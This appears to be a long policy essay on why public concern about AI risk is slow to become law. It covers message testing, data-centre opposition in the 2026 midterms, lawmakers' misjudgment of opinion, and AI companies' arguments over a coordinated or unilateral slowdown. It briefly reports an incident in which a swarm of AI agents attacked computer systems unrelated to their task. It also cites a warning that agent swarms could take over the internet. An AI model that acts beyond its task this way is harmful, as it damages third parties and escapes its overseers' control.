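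On 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. People who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks, so the researchers used this method, called maximum difference scaling, to find out which ones they prefer.

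Messages about jobs were the most persuasive on average, and messages about children also did very well. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their success didn't depend on one well-written message. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk did worst overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and came only fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds.

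The middling score for weapons matters because AI catastrophic risk includes people using AI to kill on a large scale. Respondents, especially Trump voters and the oldest, were more receptive to warnings about this than to warnings of extinction. The researchers suspect that global security concerns raised the score. Even so, the test doesn't show that people are unmoved by catastrophe. They may find it easier to believe that people will use AI as a weapon than that AI will turn on its makers.

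Theme scores could also depend heavily on a single message. One of the three on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did badly enough to drag down the theme's score. Respondents picked the other two as best about as often as worst. The three messages on extinction are likewise a small sample of the ways to talk about it.

A more basic limit of the test is that a forced choice only ranks the messages, and it would produce a ranking whether all 18 moved people or none did. Without a control group that read nothing, the researchers couldn't measure how much any message changed people's minds. Nobody signed anything either, so the test didn't measure political action. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.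 Jobs, the most popular theme, may therefore be a poor one for producing political action.

Data centres weren't among the six themes. A year later, they were what got people to collect signatures.

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction did poorly. They took these from older research and didn't test them in the survey.

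**People avoid thinking about death.** Terror management theory, developed by psychologists in the 1980s, holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and self-esteem. If this is right, a warning that everyone will die should get attention at first but soon be dismissed. Some researchers think people already active in AI safety are unusual in being able to take in such a message and act on it.

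The evidence for this theory is weaker than it was. In Many Labs 4, a replication project, psychologists in more than a dozen laboratories repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death and couldn't reproduce the result. The message test doesn't fit the theory very neatly either, because warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better than warnings about extinction, though both are about mass death. Focus groups also brought up deaths when they talked about children, mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Even if people avoid only thoughts of their own death, the warnings about weapons should have put them off too.

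**People underestimate exponential growth.** If something doubles every six months, it is 1,024 times as large after five years. Someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first six months will guess 11 times. Even educated people who know about this bias make the mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the bias makes forecasts of rapid AI progress, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, feel unrealistic.

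This could explain why people doubt particular scenarios. It fits less well with the 2018 survey in which Americans expected human-level AI decades before the experts did, or with the majority who now think AI is moving too fast. People who underestimate how fast AI will improve may still find its present speed alarming.

**Extinction is hard to relate to personal experience.** People remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives (the self-reference effect), and they judge events as more likely when examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). A parent can easily imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The nearest examples come from films such as *The Terminator*, which may make the danger seem like fiction.

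The data-centre votes support this reason more than the others, because residents could look at the site and at last month's electricity bill. It also fits the reaction to Raine's death, after which online searches for AI regulation rose from almost nothing. But a better story wouldn't sway people who doubt that the danger is real.

A June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland suggests why harms close to people's own lives might move voters. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and 42% thought that developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, compared with 33% who thought they did.

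People in lower income groups worried more. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the public sees AI as part of a system that is making life more pressured and less stable. Data centres fit this description well. A voter who feels that distant companies get rich while local bills rise can object to a data centre without having any view about superintelligence.

The researchers also looked for people who might act. They asked 15 questions, each with two opposing statements, and sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers. Five groups were more willing to take civic action and were either concerned about AI or had jobs exposed to it. The researchers recommend concentrating on two of these, which they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", partly because their members vote often and know about AI. Looking for a small, active audience makes sense if intense minorities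 drive politics, but the researchers measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

### Can a warning of extinction move people?

Other evidence suggests that extinction warnings work better than the message test implies, at least at changing beliefs. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

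About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That increase looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

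The change depended on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

If newcomers are the most persuadable, campaigners have a large potential audience, since most Americans have never heard the argument at length. But the group had only 15 people, all of whom had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Even before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% in answer to a similar question that did not assume companies would proceed unimpeded.

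The study had no comparison group that heard a talk on another subject, so some of the change could come from social pressure or from attendees giving the answers they thought the organisers wanted. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces the pressure. Soares also had a stake in the result, as both the speaker and one of the researchers. Attendees weren't surveyed after the event, so the study can't show whether the new estimates lasted or led anyone to write to a lawmaker.

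Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which did have a control group, are better evidence that extinction warnings can change beliefs. Their headlines about extinction modestly raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, at least immediately. People didn't reject the message, though terror management theory might lead us to expect that they would.

These results are compatible with the message test. A sentence about extinction can be less compelling than one about jobs but still better than no message. An hour of argument can persuade people whom a sentence wouldn't, but it reaches few people. It would take about 15,000 events the size of Harvard's to reach 1% of American adults. A book, film or television interview could reach more people, but would offer less chance to answer their doubts.

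Extinction warnings may also be better at recruiting a few committed people than at persuading many. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, including themselves, to act. Leading with extinction could be reasonable for a campaign that needs lobbyists, researchers and large donors, but probably not for one that needs a majority of a town's voters.

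### Does action on near harms lead to laws on catastrophe?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday harms make AI a more salient issue, and that politicians then face "policy demand" for rules that also reduce the larger risks. The midterms provide some support for the claim about salience. *Reason* describes data centres as practically a non-issue in 2025, but by autumn 2026 candidates were building campaigns around them. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. New governors who partly owe their wins to anger about data centres may be more willing to defy AI companies on other issues.

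Data centres also matter to catastrophic risk because companies train and run their most powerful AI systems in them. Most of the partial bans Lundry counted apply to sites that need more than 25 megawatts of electricity. The largest AI data centres use many times that, so these bans cover the sites that worry people who fear superintelligence. If enough places refused data centres, companies would have less computing power and AI might advance more slowly, whatever voters' reasons for opposing them.

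The weakness of this argument is that a local ban usually moves a data centre somewhere else. A developer that loses in Ohio can try Arkansas. Slowing the companies down would take bans across much of the United States, and they could still build abroad. In the Stockton poll, as many people nationally favoured data centres as opposed them, which suggests that opposition weakens when the site is not nearby.

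A government can also satisfy most opponents without making AI any safer. If bills are the main complaint, lawmakers can make developers pay for their own power lines and generation. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters backed a more limited measure, agreeing that the developer of a very large data centre should post a financial guarantee before receiving certain tax breaks. Such rules deal with a real problem, but a company could comply with all of them and still build a system that it can't control. The same is true of measures against other near-term harms, such as age checks that would protect children from chatbots and retraining that might help people who lose their jobs. Many voters would have no reason to keep campaigning once they had what they wanted.

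Campaigners who care mainly about extinction but talk about electricity bills might also look dishonest and lose the public's trust if people noticed, and opponents in the industry would have every reason to point it out. They can avoid this by campaigning on harms they also consider serious, and by being open about their concern over extinction. A harder problem to avoid would be that voters who never hear the argument about extinction can't insist on a law that addresses it.

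Air pollution law offers a precedent for both sides. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 when Americans could see and smell smog but few had heard of global warming. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the act's definition of an air pollutant was broad enough to include greenhouse gases, so a law that people had wanted because of a nearby harm could be used against a distant one. But the ruling came 37 years after the act, and in 2022 the court limited how far regulators could use the act to move power plants away from coal.

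The precedent depended on Congress having written a law that gave a regulator authority over pollutants in general, including ones that nobody was yet campaigning about. Most of the measures that voters passed on 3 November concern buildings, land and electricity, and no court could stretch them to cover what an AI system does. A law on harm to children could be written more broadly. It could, for instance, require companies to test their systems before release and report dangerous behaviour to a regulator with power to extend the rules to new risks. Campaigners who lead with near harms would need to win that kind of law, and if the shorter forecasts for AI are right, they would need to win it much faster than climate campaigners did.

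## Do politicians and company leaders behave as the theory predicts?

A few people could do far more to prevent an AI catastrophe than the voters of any town. Congressional leaders can bring a safety bill to a vote, and the head of an AI company can cancel a training run. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could probably slow AI down if they agreed to (*Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*).

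The three psychological explanations might apply to these people too, in forms that suit their jobs.

| Explanation | Prediction for lawmakers | Prediction for heads of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distance | They neglect dangers that lie beyond the next election | They neglect dangers that lie beyond the next product or share sale |
| Limited worry or attention | They take up AI only when prices, war and health care leave room for it | Competition and customers crowd out safety |
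| Diffusion of responsibility | Each leaves the problem to colleagues, companies or other countries | Each waits for rivals or governments to move first |

A sense that the danger is remote is a poor explanation for the behavior of at least one company head. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone who believes that can't think of the danger as remote, yet Anthropic still trains new models. AI is also Amodei's whole job, so war and grocery prices are unlikely to push it out of his mind.

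Distance in time doesn't easily explain senators' inaction either. A senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, and many forecasters now expect superhuman AI before then. A senator who believed those forecasts would have selfish reasons to care. Distance can therefore explain inaction only by senators who doubt the forecasts or think mainly about the next campaign.

### Do lawmakers know what their voters want?

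Lawmakers may fail to act on public opinion because they misjudge it. Studies from the 2010s, when Congress was failing to pass climate laws, found large errors. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, with Republicans responsible for much of the error. The researchers suspected that politicians judged opinion by the people who contacted them, and Republican citizens had been especially likely to do so.

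Lawmakers' aides made similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who help decide what their offices work on. According to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, aides from 91 offices guessed how much their districts supported five proposals, such as repealing Obamacare, and were far off. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more skewed views of district opinion. Aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

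The 91 offices were about one in six congressional offices, and they chose to take part, so the others may do better or worse. Later research on unelected elites, which the political scientist Matt Grossmann discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, also found that elites believe the public shares their opinions. It found less evidence that they generally think the public is more conservative than it is.

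These studies measured how well elites judge support for policies. The closest evidence on AI is the Punchbowl News survey of how senior congressional staff judged salience. Only 6% of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, and the October polls suggest the rest were right.

Aides could correctly judge how AI ranks among voters' concerns and still underestimate how many voters would back a strict law. This error might be largest in Republican offices. An aide who knows that President Trump favours fast development may assume that a Republican district does too, yet 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence. Researchers could test this by asking aides what share of their constituents would let the federal government block a risky AI system. Verasight found 80% support for this nationally, so an average guess of 50% would be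 far too low.

Correcting lawmakers' misjudgment of public opinion might not change much. A lawmaker with perfect information would know that most voters want AI rules, that very few base their vote on them, and that about half can't say which party has the better plan. Voting for a safety bill would win few votes and might drive away some donors. Misjudging the public could explain why lawmakers think a bill is unpopular, but they could have reason to put it off even if they knew it was popular.

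### What campaigns paid to talk about

Advertising is good evidence of what politicians think will move voters, because they pay for it. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that opposes the big technology companies, argues that campaigns poll and test a message before they spend large sums on it. The group found two Democratic ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. In the 2026 campaign, it found 136 races for Congress or governor with ads on holding technology companies to account.

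Others counted ads about data centres. *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (MediaPost, 2026) used figures from the tracking firm AdImpact. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported a count by the Absecon Group, and *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) gave a total just before the election.

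| Reported by | Date | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaPost | 3 September | Television ads related to data centres | 15,000 airings costing $7.6 million |
| Greenwood | 28 September | Candidates with digital ads about data centres | More than 700 |
| Tech Oversight | Days before the election | Democratic ads on technology companies and AI | 136 races, about $60 million |
| Otterbein and Thompson | 31 October | Midterm ads on data centres | $173 million |

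Spending surely grew as the election approached, but probably not 23-fold in eight weeks. The later total may also include online ads or count television ads more broadly. Even $173 million is only about 1.5% of the $11.6 billion in political advertising that AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* projected for the 2026 elections. That is about as small as the share of voters who treated AI or data centres as their main issue.

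Few of these ads seem to have been about catastrophe. The ads that Tech Oversight found mostly linked technology companies to living costs or to corruption in Washington. One in Nevada tied the governor to Trump's billionaire donors, such as Elon Musk, and one in Arizona tied a congressman to Jeff Bezos and handouts for data centres. Some candidates did warn about AI's dangers, and others called for a pause on data centres. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported that both parties had spent millions of dollars on ads attacking data centres.

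The ads are evidence against the idea that politicians' agendas are too full for a new issue. Candidates took up data centres within a few months, probably because they could present them as part of the cost of living. Their speed fits better with the idea that politicians focus on the next election, since an ad about electricity bills could win votes on 3 November, while a law to prevent loss of control of AI might never win any.

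Campaign professionals were still unsure how much voters' anxiety about AI itself mattered. On 29 October, five days before the election, Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported that $4 million of ads in four swing House districts would test this. About $1 million per district is a lot for a House race, but campaigns usually run messages they trust before the last week, so the timing suggests doubts about this one.

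In *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, Wilkins (2026) argued in September that neither party was willing to exploit voters' distrust of AI companies. This could be true despite the advertising figures, because a candidate can attack a data centre or a billionaire donor without promising to limit what AI companies build. The article also quotes a complaint about the huge sums spent on defeating candidates who want regulation, which would give candidates a reason to avoid that promise.

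The clearest sign that people in power leave AI risk to each other came from the White House. In July, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

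Company employees had turned to the government over AI safety, and the government handed most of the responsibility back to their employers. Trump has favoured fast development all along, which is enough to explain this decision even though it looks like diffusion of responsibility.

### Why company heads build what they fear

In September *Politico* asked more than 2,000 American adults to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins reports that 62% said they would stop and "hope that other labs see the same signs and also decide to stop", including 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. The other 38% said they would carry on. Wilkins took this to mean that most people would end the whole AI build-out if they could, but the question was only about a developer who had already seen signs of danger.

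It costs nothing to give up an imaginary company. The heads of real ones have investors, employees and rivals, and they have mostly carried on. Amodei has explained his reasons at more length than most. His case, in the September essay and in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, goes roughly like this:

1. AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so not building it would also cost lives.
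2. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI. If careful developers stayed out, others would build it, including authoritarian states.
3. How dangerous AI turns out to be depends on how people build and govern it, so a careful company can lower the risk.
4. A successful careful company can also change its rivals. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

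Amodei calls the last step a "Race to the Top", and admits that while leading gives a company more influence, it also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The critics mostly accept that Amodei is sincere but dispute steps 3 and 4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to better safety practices and one to superintelligence. If even the industry's best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, the first race doesn't make up for the second. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk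 very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so on this view a domestic slowdown can't be enough without an international deal.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much a short delay would improve safety. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a careful company with a modest lead could make a large difference, but in Lifland's view the lead would run out long before anyone had solved the problem.

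### A slowdown, if everyone else slows down

Company leaders' support for slowing AI development grew quickly in 2026, but nearly always on the condition that others slow down too. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, but warned about the limits of acting alone. It pointed to the prospect of AI that builds its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and reported that its model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code it added in May.

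Some employees put the case more strongly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Alex Zhao, also at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

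In his first essay, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm, similarly out of control, could have caused catastrophic damage.

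Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with governments' help, on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each new model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so, not that companies stop training new models.

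*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, both responded favourably to the call for a slowdown. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the call as gaining traction among heads of the largest companies. So three rivals now publicly supported a slowdown, but none had announced one that didn't depend on the others.

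### Does antitrust law stop companies from agreeing?

Antitrust law is one obstacle to a joint slowdown by AI companies. In most industries, people would lose out if competitors agreed to delay better products, and American law prohibits many such agreements. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI companies should not be "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

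Amodei wrote in his essay that some forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. The Associated Press reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). On 18 September, six days after the essay came out, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

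The lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence, because even if a court decided that several executives who each praised the same essay hadn't agreed to anything, the companies would still have to pay for their defence. A rule meant to protect customers from price-fixing could therefore make it harder for companies to find out whether their rivals would slow down too.

Legal scholars disagree more about the remedy than about the difficulty. In March, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argued that policymakers already had the tools to let companies work together on safety. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argued that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, even a verified one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group,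 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

Antitrust law explains only part of the companies' conduct. It gives them a good reason not to agree privately to limit training, but a weak reason not to slow down alone, because no antitrust rule obliges a company to train its next model. Each company may also admit outside evaluators on its own. Companies may even jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all, since American courts generally protect lobbying from antitrust claims even when competitors do it together.

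### Should one company stop first?

In October and November 2026, people who worry about AI catastrophe argued over a proposal called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Its supporters think anyone who believes their company is building something that might kill everyone should stop now and tell the world why. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would still welcome a global pause but didn't want campaigners to rely mainly on people stopping alone.

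Alexander also wanted to keep open a fallback plan in which the more responsible companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before less careful rivals catch up. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, defends similar reasoning. Decker argues that safety measures such as extra monitoring or a delayed release take money and time, which a company can spare only if it is ahead, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

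In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) replied that the fallback plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race. In each case, people decide that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good side, and that they must therefore build it first. Every company can reason this way, including those the others consider reckless.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that both sides were debating the wrong kind of pause. In his version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, and perhaps running smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff who did this work to alignment research and to products based on its existing models. If this doesn't persuade other companies to pause, the company resumes training.

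Irving sees two advantages in a company pausing on its own instead of waiting for an agreement. It can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that suits everyone. And an agreement in which each company promises to pause if the others do would require each to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, which companies seldom do. He also thinks existing models are so underused that a company could keep growing for years without better ones.

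Irving has had little success with company heads. He told Reed that they don't want to hear the argument and "only want to do the non-unilateral things." Lifland's group agrees with Irving that someone should pause AI development soon, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China still seemed determined to race, the group would want American development to resume as slowly as possible without losing.

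### Duty, deadlock or self-interest?

Diffusion of responsibility doesn't describe the company heads very well. A bystander can hope that somebody else is already helping, but Amodei can't think this about AI companies. He wrote that each of them should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. His reason for continuing to build AI is closer to low perceived efficacy, because he argues that others would build dangerous AI anyway, so stopping would achieve too little.

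The companies say they face a collective action problem. A simple game shows how much the outcome depends on what they privately want. Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or race. The table shows how much one of them values each result, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), under two assumptions about its preferences.

| What the company does | What its rival does | Value if it most wants to win | Value if it most wants safety |
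|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |

A company that most wants to win does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If both companies are in this position, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get a payoff of 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Promises to hold back won't help, because each company would gain by breaking them, so somebody has to enforce the deal.

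A company that most wants safety is in what game theorists call an assurance game. It prefers to slow down if its rival does, and to race only if its rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Such companies need evidence about each other more than punishment, and Amodei's embedded evaluators could supply that evidence.

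Irving's temporary pause makes going first less risky. Suppose a company that slows alone soon notices and resumes racing, so that the worst result is worth 0.8 instead of 0. Slowing is then the better choice whenever *p* is above about 17%. This helps only companies that want safety most, because one that mainly wants to win would still prefer to race unless its own pause made its rivals more likely to pause.

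Real companies have more than one rival, which makes it harder for each to be confident that the others will slow down too. If a company has three rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all three do is about 51%. The chance is lower still when some rivals are Chinese, because an American company knows less about what they would do and American law doesn't bind them. Axios reports that both companies and policymakers fear that a slowdown by the United States alone would give China the lead. This is the best evidence for the companies' claim that they face a collective action problem.

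Self-interest would produce much of the same behaviour. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic published its June call for a slowdown days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $965 billion. Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", meaning that it advertises its products by saying how dangerous they are. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

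A slowdown can also help a company that is behind by giving it time to catch up. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and launched an AI company, xAI, that July. Since leaders and laggards can both gain from a slowdown, their public support for one is weak evidence of their motives. Their refusal to stop alone is equally weak evidence, because a company that sincerely feared a reckless rival would also refuse.

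Actions that require a company to give something up are more informative than its warnings. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and gave $40 million to the Public First network. In his November essay, Amodei called for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The limit would restrict Anthropic, whose AI already writes most of its code. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. These actions count against the view that the company's warnings are only marketing. But Amodei says that good safety practices attract recruits, so the benefits of some of these steps make up for the sacrifice, and Anthropic hasn't yet taken Irving's step of giving up training for a while.

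On this evidence, the companies seem to face a collective action problem that their commercial interests make harder to solve. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on hopes for AI, so an executive who stopped first would have to explain the decision to many investors. Diffusion of responsibility may matter more inside the companies, where thousands of employees can each leave a decision to their managers. But the 1,200 who signed the July statement were at least willing to ask for help in public.

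Regulators could help distinguish deadlock from self-interest by publishing a list of safety agreements they would not prosecute. If the companies then agreed on limits, let evaluators check them and kept to them even when a rival's new model was selling well, fear of each other and of the law would have been holding them back from agreeing sooner. If each company found a new reason to wait, self-interest would be the better explanation. Researchers could also interview executives in confidence, asking separately whether they feel a duty to stop, whether stopping would reduce the danger and what they would lose by stopping. The most useful answers would come from former executives who hold no shares in the companies.

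## When the public is concerned, why might law still not follow?

Heads of AI companies say they can't slow down alone, and most voters want the government to make them slow down. Yet by 4 December 2026 Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk. Party leaders can keep a bill from reaching a vote, a president can veto it, and an industry can spend millions opposing it, however near or frightening the public finds the danger. These obstacles, rather than anyone's psychology, may be the main reason no law has passed.

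A law could also pass even if few people base their votes on AI. The morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI hadn't been a deciding issue for voters outside some local contests. He still thought strong legislation had become much more likely, because Democrats had won large majorities in both houses of Congress.

### When policy follows opinion

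The political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka compare the public to a thermostat. People ask for more of a policy when they think there is too little, and stop once the government supplies enough. In simplified form, *D* = *W* − *P*, where *D* is people's demand for more of the policy, *W* is the amount they want and *P* is the amount in place. When *D* is large, a responsive government raises *P*.

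Suppose the strictness of AI rules is rated from 0 to 10, the public wants 8, and current law is at 2. Demand for stricter rules is the difference, 6. If Congress passes a modest law that raises strictness to 5, demand falls to 3, although nobody fears AI any less. Fewer people would then tell pollsters they want more regulation, and a weak law could remove much of the pressure for a strong one.

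Wlezien and Soroka studied how public opinion and public spending respond to each other in the United States, Britain and Canada. Governments followed opinion more closely on prominent subjects such as health and defence than on obscure ones. The public also responded less clearly to spending in federal systems, where people can't easily tell which government is doing what. Both findings are discouraging for AI policy, because few voters rank the issue highly and Congress, the White House and the states are all trying to make policy at once.

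Research by Jason Barabas and others finds that organised interests have more influence when the public pays little attention to an issue. A senator risks little by siding with a donor on an obscure clause, because few voters will hear of it, while the donor certainly will.

Even very popular policies often aren't adopted. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 policies across the American states and found that the law matched majority opinion about half the time, and more often on prominent issues.

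A 2026 Verasight survey found 80% support for letting the federal government block a risky AI system. If AI were a typical issue, a law would have slightly less than a 50% chance of passing by 2030, so the lack of one after a few months needs no special explanation. That offers little reassurance to forecasters who expect superhuman AI by 2028.

### Did industry or indifference delay climate laws?

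Climate politics has a longer record. Leah Stokes found that after American states, including Ohio and Arizona, passed clean-energy laws, electric utilities and fossil-fuel companies pushed to have them weakened or repealed. Legislators and lobbyists often had not foreseen a law's effects when it passed. Once the companies understood what it would cost them, they fought it in committees, regulators' offices and courts, where few citizens were watching.

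Matto Mildenberger compared the United States, Norway and Australia and found that carbon-polluting industries had allies on both sides of politics. Business owners had influence in right-wing parties and industrial unions in left-wing parties, so opponents of climate policy had a say whoever won. He and Michaël Aklin also argued that governments held back mainly because of domestic fights between those who would gain and those who would lose from climate policy, rather than fear that other countries would free-ride.

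Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied that a collective action problem could produce much the same behaviour, so the pattern doesn't rule one out. Voters have also rejected climate policy directly. In Washington state, 59% voted against a carbon tax in 2016, although industry spent little to oppose it. In 2018 they rejected a carbon fee by a similar margin after oil companies had spent about $30 million. The companies' spending might explain the second result, but the first is hard to explain that way. Public support for climate policy was broad but fell when voters faced a cost.

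Organised opposition and public indifference also reinforce each other. Stokes found that in Ontario the governing party lost between 4 and 10% of the vote in areas near wind turbines because the neighbours cared a great deal, while the wider public, which benefited from the turbines, didn't reward the party for them. Opponents of data centres are now in a similar position to those neighbours, and supporters of a federal law against AI catastrophe are in a similar position to the wider public.

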